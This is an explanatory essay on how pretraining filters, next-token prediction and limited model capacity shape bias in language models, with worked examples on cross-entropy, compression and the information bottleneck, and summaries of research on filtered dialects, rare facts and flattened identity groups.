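Some of this filtering worked as intended. The Western women whose mentions were removed most often were pornographic actors. But word lists ignore context. The Shutterstock list matched "dick" most often, presumably including some men called Dick. HateBase, a list meant to find slurs, had "married to" among its five most frequent matches.

In June 2026, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, published a wider audit. It covered four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that check the requests and replies of a finished assistant. They compared sentences that mentioned transgender people or identities with sentences that mentioned cisgender ones. These are the percentages that each system flagged:

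| System | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list (filter) | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| HateBase word list (filter) | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 21.5 | 38.1 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6 | 68.3 |

These rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they don't show what share of all writing about transgender people is removed. Suppose the filters flag ten of 1,000 sentences about some group, and the Shutterstock list accounts for eight of those ten. Its rate in a table like this would be 80%, although it removed under 1% of the sentences. The audit does show that, among flagged sentences, those that mention transgender people are more likely to have been flagged by the Shutterstock list.

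The same caution applies to the most extreme result, that the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans. A region needed only 50 flagged sentences to enter the analysis, so a few repetitive advertisements could have had a large effect.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. For example, the Dolma classifier had flagged a sentence about how to examine a wart, which one student wanted to keep as health information. The true error rate is probably lower than 88.5%, because the researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, which are likely to be the doubtful cases. Two students from one research group also can't represent everyone whose writing might be removed. Even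 so, the mistakes would matter unless the filters were much more accurate on the remaining text.

### How a quality filter works

Quality filters usually remove far more text than toxicity filters do. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, released in 2020, was an influential early one. Its developers took reference text that they considered good, namely Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, and a random sample of Common Crawl. They then trained a classifier to tell the two apart. For a document *d*, a classifier of this type computes

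$$P(\text{reference}\mid d)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(b+\sum_i w_i x_i)\big)}$$

where *x*ᵢ measures how often a word or short phrase appears in the document, *w*ᵢ is a weight learned in training, and *b* is a constant. Words that are commoner in the reference text get positive weights, and words that are commoner on the ordinary web get negative ones.

Suppose *b* is 0 and the weights are 1.5 for "senate", 0.5 for "however", −0.5 for "my" and −1 for "yummy". A page that uses "senate" and "however" once each has a sum of 2 and a score of 0.88. A page that uses "my" twice and "yummy" once has a sum of −2 and a score of 0.12. The developer keeps pages with high scores and discards most of the others.

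The classifier learns what encyclopedias, published books and news articles have in common, including their topics and their formal, impersonal style. People who write that way tend to be educated professionals. The procedure does not check whether a page is true, useful or well written. During training, a careful recipe blog is a negative example only because it came from Common Crawl.

Other developers have used the same method with different reference text. For FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 collection, developers had a language model grade pages for educational value, then trained a classifier to imitate the grades.

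### School newspapers and personal websites

Gururangan and colleagues wanted to know whose writing the GPT-3 filter scored highest. Web pages seldom reveal much about their authors, so the team used school newspapers, which can be linked to a location. They rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description, ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high schools, and compared each school's average score with official data on the school and its area.

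Articles from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was small. Scores were one percentage point higher for each doubling of local home values, or for each 17-point increase in the percentage of adults with degrees. Combined, the team's estimates imply that a school in a fully urban county, where 60% of neighbouring adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, would score about 12 points higher than an otherwise similar school in a fully rural county where those figures are 20% and $100,000.

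The team also reported that all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. Some of the social skew may therefore come from differences in what students in different places write about.

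The filter's scores had little to do with other standards of quality. It scored unreliable news outlets about as highly as reliable ones, and it disfavoured Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays. On essays from an English exam for foreign students, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The exam question affected the filter's scores far more, with essays about advertising scoring about 70 points above essays about travelling in a group.

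Lucy and colleagues extended this work to filters behind several later models, such as Meta's first LLaMA. If a filter had no preference among topics, keeping the top-scoring 10% of pages would keep about 10% of each topic, and removing the bottom 10% would remove about 10% of each. Instead, the results depended on the reference text:

| Reference text | Topic kept most | Topic removed most |
|---|---|---|
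| Wikipedia | Research and universities (26% kept) | Cleaning and other services (22% removed) |
| Pages linked from Reddit | News and media (32% kept) | Property (20% removed) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media (28% kept) | Blogs (21% removed) |

The filters also favored some jobs and roles over others. The Reddit-based filter kept 43% of pages from game developers' websites and removed 31% of those from home inspectors' websites. The Wikipedia-based filter favored pages by sopranos and conductors over those by wedding planners and women who described themselves as "momma".

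Pages by people in prestigious occupations scored slightly higher overall, but a country's wealth made no clear difference. To the researchers' surprise, nearly all the filters favoured individuals' pages over those of organisations, which tended to be shorter and more repetitive. Quality filters favour educated prose, but they also remove a lot of advertising.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that quality filters removed more mentions of men than of women, which doesn't fit a simple story about privilege. Their Wikipedia-based filter, for instance, removed 15.1% of mentions of Western men and 12.7% of mentions of Western women, whereas word lists showed the reverse pattern. The Wikipedia-based filter was also ineffective against abuse. It kept about 90% of the sentences that the toxicity filters had flagged, compared with 85% of all sentences.

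### African American Language

Dialect gives a more direct test of whether filters remove a community's own way of writing. African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar, in which "he be driving" means he drives habitually. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public training collections for it. They found it in 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which was only lightly filtered, and in 0.007% of the original RedPajama. In FineWeb-Edu they found it in 0.0009%, a two-hundredth of the share in RedPajama-v2.

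These counts come from an error-prone classifier developed on tweets. Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked 1,054 of the texts it had picked out of C4. They found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts in every band of classifier confidence. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

Some of the text that did contain such features was a poor guide to how people talk. The annotators thought that native speakers were unlikely to have written 51% of this text in the filtered version of C4. Most of that 51% looked machine-made, and some came from companies borrowing the style for marketing, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below." About 12% of the documents that the classifier found in filtered C4 shared at least eight consecutive tokens with hip-hop lyrics. A model trained on this collection would learn something about the dialect,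 but much of what it learned would come from songs, advertisements and imitations.

Deas and colleagues ran 16 automatic filters on samples of African American Language and White Mainstream English from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American Language texts. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text, which is odd if Wikipedia-based filters simply penalize informal writing, and the paper doesn't explain this result.

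In a separate test, most of the filters treated transcripts of real conversations better than tweets or lyrics. Few such transcripts exist online, so Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources has more effect than the filters on how much of the dialect enters the training data.

### Why developers filter, and what they repeat

Developers mostly judge a filter by the benchmark scores of models trained on the text it keeps, and filtering often raises those scores. Penedo and colleagues (2024), who built FineWeb-Edu, reported that a small model trained on it scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, compared with 33% for a model trained on their broader FineWeb collection. However, Lucy and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which discarding too much text with a quality classifier made models worse at various tasks.

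A benchmark built from academic exams favors educational text. Deas and colleagues point out that such a benchmark contains little or no African American Language, so a developer who compares filters by benchmark score has no reason to notice that one of them removed nearly all of it from the training data. The scores also don't measure bias, even though the choice of filter can change how strongly a model stereotypes.

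After filtering, developers decide how often to train the model on each source. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reports that OpenAI went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times in training GPT-3 but used less than half of its filtered Common Crawl text. On average, a sentence from Wikipedia was therefore used nearly eight times as often as one from the filtered web. Developers now seldom publish such details. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most recent ones described their filters vaguely or not at all, and that the reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 didn't mention filtering harmful text.

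## Why next-token prediction rewards matching the text

Once a developer has chosen the documents and decided how often to repeat each one, pretraining trains the model only to give a high probability to the token that comes next in the text. That is enough to make the model copy the skews in its training text, even if nobody wants it to.

### Cross-entropy and divergence

The penalty for each prediction depends only on *q*, the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and equals −log₂ *q* bits. It is 0 bits if that probability was 1, 1 bit if it was a half, and about 10 bits if it was a thousandth. The average penalty over all the tokens in a text is the cross-entropy, which developers usually call the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) computes it with natural logarithms, as developers normally do, which changes the unit but not which model does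 best.

Now suppose that some context occurs many times in the text, and that the token *x* follows it in a fraction *p(x)* of cases. If the model gives that token a probability of *q(x)*, its average cost in this context is

$$H(p,q)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x)$$

Adding and subtracting the same quantity splits the cost in two:

$$H(p,q)=\underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)}_{H(p)}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{D(p\,\|\,q)}$$

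The first part, *H(p)*, is the entropy of the text, or how unpredictable the next token is even for someone who knows all the frequencies. No model can change it. The second part, *D(p‖q)*, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities.

The divergence can't be negative. For any positive number *z*, ln *z* is at most *z* − 1, and the two are equal only when *z* is 1. Putting *q(x)/p(x)* in place of *z* gives

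$$-D(p\,\|\,q)\,\ln 2=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\;\le\;\sum_x \big(q(x)-p(x)\big)\;\le\;0$$

because the probabilities in *q* add up to no more than 1 and those in *p* add up to exactly 1. The divergence is therefore zero only when *q* equals *p* for every token. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, whatever those are.

### What an even split costs

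Take an invented text in which "The engineer said that" is followed by "he" 80% of the time and by "she" 20% of the time. The table shows the average cost of the pronoun for models with different habits:

| Probability of "he" | Average cost in bits | Extra cost (the divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.278 |
| 75% | 0.732 | 0.010 |
| 80% | 0.722 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.786 | 0.064 |
| 99% | 1.340 | 0.618 |

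Each time the phrase occurs, a model that gives "he" and "she" equal probability has a loss about 0.28 bits higher than a model that copies the skew. For a model that exaggerates the skew to 99%, the extra loss is more than twice as large, so amplification must have some cause other than the pretraining objective. A model that says "he" 75% of the time has an extra loss of only a hundredth of a bit, so training exerts little pressure to get the last few percentage points right.

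The small adjustments that make up training also move the model towards 80%. Each time "he" comes next, training raises the model's internal score for "he" in proportion to how far the probability of "he" fell short of 100%. Each time "she" comes next, training lowers that score in proportion to the probability the model gave "he". If the model gives "he" a probability of 50%, 100 sentences produce 80 upward pushes of 0.5 and 20 downward pushes of 0.5, for a net upward push of 30. At 80%, the upward pushes total 80 × 0.2 and the downward ones 20 × 0.8. Both are 16, so the score stays where it is. At 90%, the downward pushes total 18 and the upward ones 8, so the score falls.

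### How context changes the target

The figure of 80% is an average over many documents, and a model can do better than match an average. Suppose that the 100 sentences divide up as follows:

| Earlier in the document | Followed by "he" | Followed by "she" |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer has a man's name | 55 | 0 |
| The engineer has a woman's name | 0 | 15 |
| Nothing reveals the engineer's sex | 25 | 5 |

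A model that ignores the earlier text can't get its average loss below 0.722 bits per sentence. One that uses the names has a loss of zero in the first 70 sentences and 0.650 bits in each of the other 30, which averages 0.195. Using the context therefore saves 0.527 bits per sentence, nearly twice what copying the overall skew saved. The better model will hardly ever call an engineer named Maria "he". When it has no clue, however, it produces "he" 83% of the time, slightly more often than the model that ignores context, because that is the frequency in the sentences without clues.

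Besides names, a model can use the type of document to predict pronouns. The minutes of an engineering society from 1955 and a blog by a recent graduate use pronouns in different proportions, so a model that can tell them apart will predict both better. A base model therefore learns a different set of frequencies for each kind of document it can recognise, and its degree of bias depends partly on the user's prompt. This may be one reason why the models Kazemi and colleagues tested favoured men more in scripts than in direct answers, though those models had also been through post-training.

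The derivation assumed that a context occurs many times, but most long passages occur only once. After a unique passage, the frequency of the actual next token is 100%, so a model could push its loss on the training text below the true entropy by memorising the text. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) proves that models trained to approach the entropy of their text predict new text better than models trained to go beyond it, and reports the same result in experiments with small models. A useful model has to group similar passages and learn how often each token comes next across the group. Which passages it groups together depends partly on how much detail a model of limited size can keep.

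### Prediction as compression

The bits in these calculations are the same bits that a computer uses to store a file. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the shortest possible code for messages from a source has an average length equal to the source's entropy. A method called arithmetic coding gets within a couple of bits of that length, and it needs only a model that predicts the next symbol:

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1. Divide it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so that "he" gets 0 to 0.8 and "she" gets 0.8 to 1.
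2. Keep the part that belongs to the token that actually comes next, and divide that part in the same way for the following token. If "was" has a probability of 50% and comes first in the order, "he was" gets 0 to 0.4, and "she was" gets 0.8 to 0.9.
3. At the end of the text, store a binary number that lies inside the final interval. A wide interval contains a short number, and a narrow one may need many digits.
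4. To recover the text, run the same model, divide the intervals in the same way, and see which token's interval contains the number at each step.

The width of the final interval is the product of all the probabilities, so the number needs about as many bits as the sum of the penalties −log₂ *q*. "He was" adds 1.3 bits to the file and "she was" adds 3.3. A compressor fitted to this text stores sentences about male engineers in less space, just as Morse code uses a single dot for the letter E. If it used equal space for both pronouns, the file would grow by 0.28 bits per engineer.

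Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tested this with real language models in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, shrank a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. It also compressed images and sound more than the standard formats did, though its developers had trained it mainly on text. The Wikipedia result is less impressive than it looks, because Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia and the model had probably seen many of the same articles. The 8.3% also leaves out the model itself, which anyone unpacking the file would need and which brings the total to 140 gigabytes.

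Delétang and colleagues also used compressors to generate text, but the results with gzip were poor. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) proved that a good compressor can be turned into a good predictor if it is *monotone*, meaning that texts earlier in alphabetical order also get earlier codes. Arithmetic coding has this property. Any efficient predictor whose loss is within δ bits of the minimum can be converted into an efficient monotone compressor whose code length is within δ + 2 bits of the best possible. The reverse conversion turns an efficient monotone compressor within δ bits of the best length into an efficient predictor within δ bits of the minimum loss. These bounds are totals for a whole document, so the extra 2 bits are negligible for anything longer than a few sentences.

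The second half of the proof uses a compressor to generate text by decompressing random bits. A text with a 10-bit code will turn up about once in 1,024 tries, and one with an 11-bit code about half as often, so texts with short codes come out most often. A good compressor for text in which engineers are mostly men will therefore generate stories in which engineers are mostly men.

The claim that "language modelling is compression" is now a theorem for order-preserving (monotone) compressors, but it is false for compressors in general if one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Mazor and colleagues show that if they exist, some data sources have a perfect compressor that does not preserve order, yet every efficient predictor does badly on those sources.

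### No term for truth, fairness or reasons

The loss depends only on *p* and *q*. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of the sentences beginning "Scientists say we use only" repeat the myth about 10% of our brains. A model that matches this frequency has an average loss of 0.9 bits. A model that gives the myth a probability of 1% because it is false has an average loss of 4.7 bits. Truth affects the loss only by affecting what people write. For example, most published sums are correct, so a model that can add will predict them better than one that can't.

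The training loss doesn't measure fairness either. It penalizes a slur no more than a polite word that is equally common in that position. Developers could add a penalty for using "he" and "she" unevenly, but they would first have to decide which jobs should have an even split and in what kinds of writing, and they can't determine that from the frequencies in the text.

The loss also doesn't depend on *why* a word appears as often as it does. "She" might follow "the engineer" only 20% of the time because few engineers are women, because reporters mostly interview the owners of firms, or because a filter removed pages by women. All three produce the same frequency and the same adjustments to the model. A writer's motives can still matter indirectly, since a model that recognises an advertisement can predict praise for the product. Training rewards that recognition to the extent that it improves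 next-word prediction.

### When the likely answer beats the right one

If pretraining shapes a model this strongly, its effects should show up even in tasks that have nothing to do with frequency. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested that prediction on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 11 tasks, most of which a simple rule can solve. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-token prediction.) Their reasoning starts from Bayes' rule:

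$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\;\propto\;P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The last factor is how common the answer is as text. It shouldn't matter when only one answer fits the input, but a model that is slightly unsure which answers fit will lean towards the more common ones.

McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet. The messages included 100 sentences from a news site and versions of them with the words shuffled. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. When it had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the correct answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was an unlikely one. When asked to count letters, it answered 30 instead of 29, which appears less often in print.

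GPT-4 also had trouble with rare tasks. People often hide spoilers online with a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, while the 12-place version appears less than a hundredth as often. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher, but it decoded the 12-place version of the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English, as one would expect from a system that falls back on likely text.

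McCoy and colleagues list social biases among the effects of next-token prediction, but they base this on earlier research, since none of their own experiments measured stereotypes. Bayes' rule suggests how the two are connected. On a smudged page, the marks after "The engineer said that" might fit "she" three times as well as "he". With the 80/20 frequencies from before, the weight for "he" is 0.8 × 1 and the weight for "she" is 0.2 × 3, so "he" is still more likely, at 57%, even though the marks favour "she". On a clean page the marks would be clear enough to outweigh the frequencies, so stereotypes should do the most damage where the evidence about a person is weak or missing.

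The effect is weaker in models that reason before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better on rare tasks than earlier models, and it was almost as accurate at forming acronyms from the second letters of words (99.9%) as from the first (100%). But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely, and it generally used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely text.

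Newer models make far fewer mistakes of this kind. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (September 2026), a study of how easily AI agents are swayed, tested six models on counting letters. Accuracy was 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with a lot of it, and the two Claude models made no errors either way. The test didn't vary how common the right answer was, so it can't show whether the remaining errors lean towards common numbers.

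People also lean towards what is common. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) compared people with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini on a word-listing task used in psychology. For people and both models, how common a word is was the best predictor of how often they produced it, and the effect was about the same size. McCoy and colleagues have more telling evidence because their tasks had a right answer that didn't depend on frequency. But this also limits how well their results apply to bias. Reasoning helps with a cipher because the answer can be worked out, whereas a request for a story about an engineer leaves the engineer's sex open, so a model can't deduce it from the prompt.

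### What falling loss means for bias

Models have recently become much better at matching text. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's base models and proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure of progress (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). The losses, in natural-logarithm units, include about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%.

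OpenAI gave figures for 13 models, and the research group METR fitted a trend to them, leaving out an internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The LessWrong user gw thinks OpenAI probably fixed long-standing problems with pretraining and then applied two years of accumulated research at once (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). Mowshowitz notes that the held-out sample is small and that a change of tokenizer may have affected some scores, but he doubts that the acceleration is an artefact (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

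When two models are tested on the same text, the text's entropy is the same for both, so the model with the lower loss also has the lower divergence, meaning that its probabilities are, on average, closer to the frequencies in the text. As loss falls, a model that exaggerated a skew in the text should exaggerate it less, and a model that missed the skew should start to reproduce it. Neither change makes the model more accurate about the world if the text misrepresents the world.

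Average loss can also fall a great deal without weakening a stereotype. In the engineer example, learning to read names cut the loss by 73%, from 0.722 to 0.195, while the default share of "he" rose from 80% to 83%. OpenAI measured its loss on its own computer code, which rarely mentions nurses or plumbers. Learning whether a drop in loss changed the treatment of women engineers would require measuring the loss, or better, the pronouns themselves, in sentences about engineers.

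The loss also doesn't describe the assistant that people use. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example of how much that stage can change. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Two assistants with equal loss could differ just as much in bias. Even for a base model, the loss describes the probabilities of words, and the rule that picks words from those probabilities can produce text more lopsided than the probabilities themselves.

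Developers also keep changing the text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They judged the models by benchmark scores because loss on a fixed text doesn't fairly compare models trained on different collections. Each new collection also has its own frequencies for "he" and "she" after "the engineer", and the next model learns to match them.

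## What compression keeps, merges and drops

Training rewards a model for matching every frequency in its text, but no model has room to store them all. One of Meta's Llama 3 models has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 2,000 tokens per parameter. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a parameter can hold by training small models on random tokens. Random tokens have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The models memorised at most about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much random text they were trained on. At that rate, the Llama model could hold one bit for every 520 tokens of its training text, or roughly one per page.

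The exact figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter on a task with random labels. Either way, the model has to discard most of the detail. When Morris and colleagues switched to real text, their models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then memorised less as they learned patterns that hold across passages. The researchers suggest this may be because a model without room for each passage has to share information between passages.

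The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) popularised the idea of lossy compression, which saves space by permanently discarding some of the data, in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. He began with a photocopier at a German construction company. In 2013, it copied a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and the copy looked sharp but labelled all three rooms 14.13.

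The photocopier is a good comparison, but the JPEG is misleading in two ways. First, a JPEG always opens as the same picture, whereas a model writes new text. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a reply on a computer science blog, suggests orange juice concentrate instead, because training removes the randomness from human writing and generation adds new randomness. Second, a JPEG drops fine variations in colour all over the picture because human eyes barely notice them, as Conklin explains in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*. A language model loses detail much less evenly, and may reproduce a famous speech word for word but confuse two villages.

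### Two occupations and one rule

Suppose a training text has 1,000 sentences about a common occupation, 5% of them with male pronouns and the rest with female ones. It has only 10 sentences about a rare occupation, and half of those are male. A model with plenty of room would learn both rates. A model without it could treat the occupations as one and use their combined rate, which is 55 in 1,010, or about 5.4%. Here is the cost of predicting the pronouns, using the penalty of −log₂ *q* bits from the previous section:

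| Occupation | Sentences | Bits with separate rates | Bits with one shared rate | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1,000 | 286.4 | 286.7 | 0.3 |
| Rare | 10 | 10.0 | 21.4 | 11.4 |
| Both | 1,010 | 296.4 | 308.1 | 11.7 |

Sharing a rate uses only about 12 extra bits in total, which is what three parameters can hold by Morris and colleagues' estimate. To save those bits, the model would have to store both the rare occupation's rate and some way of recognising the occupation, and it could probably save more by using that space for something common. If the second occupation also had 1,000 sentences, half of them male, sharing a rate would use 411 extra bits, and learning the difference would be much more worthwhile.

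The merger barely changes the model's loss, but it erases the rare occupation's pattern. Men were half of its workers in the training text but are about one in 18 in the model's output. The training objective alone would favour the true rates, but the model amplifies the bias because it has too little capacity to store both patterns. A pronoun count across both occupations wouldn't reveal this, because the combined share of men is still the correct 5.4%. Merging can also weaken a stereotype, because it pulls rare cases towards common ones. If all ten sentences about the rare occupation had been about women, the shared rate would have given it a few men.

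Real networks seem to allocate their limited capacity in a similar way, though they don't keep a table of rates. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and checked whether models could recall details such as each person's birth date and university. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the text, but about 80% of the details when they made up 40%. Below the threshold between those two levels, more training hardly helped. A 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

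Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. A model with limited capacity lowers its loss most by storing whatever saves the most bits for the space it takes, and a biography that appears less often than some threshold saves too few bits to be worth storing. One of their remedies was to delete some of the biographies at random, so that each remaining one appeared more often. The models then memorised more biographies in total. Larger models had lower thresholds, so the percentages don't apply to today's systems.

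### Rare facts

Studies of real facts also find that frequency matters. For each of a set of quiz questions, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000. The team then retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for some questions. It did much worse on those that had originally had many documents, which suggests that the documents had caused the correct answers. By extrapolation, a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts.

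That forecast now looks too pessimistic, at least for facts in Wikipedia. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 of them. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as recalled if the model could also answer ordinary questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro, in per cent:

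| | Little-read pages | Popular pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5 | 99.5 |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3 | 84.6 |

Reasoning before answering raised recall by 20 points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones. Much of the detail that seemed lost was therefore still in the model, but hard to recall when the question didn't resemble the original passage. Small models, however, lack many of the facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of them, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

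Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, and storage may still limit what models know about more obscure ones. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, down to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved greatly at reasoning. A model can replace many worked examples of a skill with a general method, but it can't work out the year a particular student contest began. Li's test can't distinguish a fact the model never stored from one it stored but can't recall, so the results don't contradict Calderon and colleagues.

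When sources disagree, models often give only the more common version. For example, some websites say Mother Teresa was born on 26 August 1910, and others say 27 August. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions with more than one documented answer. The best model, Kimi K3, gave all the documented answers to 52.4% of the questions and only some to another 45.3%. Models were more likely to give every answer when the less common one appeared in more documents. This is only a correlation, because the documents came from a public web collection that may differ from what each model was trained on. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of complete answers by 14 points, so the model had probably learned some of the answers it left out without reasoning.

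It makes little difference to bias whether the model has lost a detail or can't retrieve it. If it can't recall anything specific about an obscure engineer, it will probably fall back on what is usual for engineers.

### The information bottleneck

There is a standard formula for deciding which detail to keep. Let *X* be the text so far, *Y* the text that follows, and *Z* the model's internal representation of *X*, meaning the numbers it computes while reading. The information bottleneck method looks for the representation that minimises

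$$I(X;Z)-\beta\,I(Y;Z)$$

*I* stands for mutual information, the number of bits of information one thing gives about another. *I(X;Z)* measures how much the representation retains about the text so far, and *I(Y;Z)* measures how much it reveals about what comes next. β sets how many bits of storage are worth using to gain one bit of information about what comes next. The best representation is identical for every text when β is close to zero, and keeps everything that helps prediction when β is very large.

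In the example of the two occupations, a representation that separates them retains 0.080 more bits per sentence about the input and 0.0116 more bits about the pronoun than one that merges them. Separating them is therefore better only if β is above 6.9. If each occupation had 1,000 sentences, the threshold would be similar, at 4.9. In this formula, a rare distinction adds few bits per sentence because it seldom comes up, but storing it in the parameters takes up the same room however seldom the model uses it. The bottleneck therefore explains why models drop detail that doesn't help prediction, but explaining why they drop rare detail first also requires the limit on storage.

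In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 samples of web text to estimate both quantities at different points in the training of OLMo 2, an open model. In the versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the representations first gained information about the following text. Then, as the loss levelled off, they shed information about the input and moved towards the theoretical limit, where every bit retained about the input is also a bit about what follows. The 1-billion-parameter version went through the first phase but not the second.

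They then compared 47 finished open models on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions. The ratio *I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z)*, which is 1 at the limit, had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance. Information about the following text had almost no correlation on its own (0.08), so the better models differed from the others in retaining less other information. The amount of information in a model's representations about which of two replies people preferred had a stronger correlation with performance, at 0.76.

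Conklin and colleagues' measurements do not fully support their conclusion that models learn an "optimal compression" of the internet. Most long contexts occur only once, so the team had to estimate the information from sequences of one to four tokens. They also used a simpler and looser limit than the true bottleneck. Earlier research on small networks found that the compression phase can depend on details of the network's design, and that networks can generalise without it. The correlations come from models that differ in many other ways, and none of the benchmarks measured bias.

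### Flattened groups

If models merge rare patterns into common ones, they should make the members of a social group sound too much alike. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested this with 3,200 people and four models, including GPT-4, in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024). They asked about topics such as immigration and what it is like to be a woman in America, and told the models to answer as a member of one of 16 groups. They collected 100 answers from each model for each group and question.

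The models' answers were less varied than people's on nearly every measure. Answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically fell into only three of the study's five categories. When asked to speak as a non-binary person, the models often produced complaints about others ignoring their pronouns, as if every non-binary person had the same experience. One human participant explained that he was transmasculine and used both "he" and "they".

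Cross-entropy can't fully explain the flattening, because a model minimises it by matching the text, including less common answers. Wang and colleagues blame it because, they say, it rewards a model for producing the likelier answer. Limited capacity could explain some of the flattening, since models merge rare details, such as opinions that few members of a small group have written down. But developers had also trained all four models to hold conversations, and the researchers suspect that this made the GPT models especially uniform. They ran no base models, so their results can't separate the effect of this training from that of limited capacity. Making GPT-4's word choices more random turned its text into gibberish before its opinions became as varied as people's.

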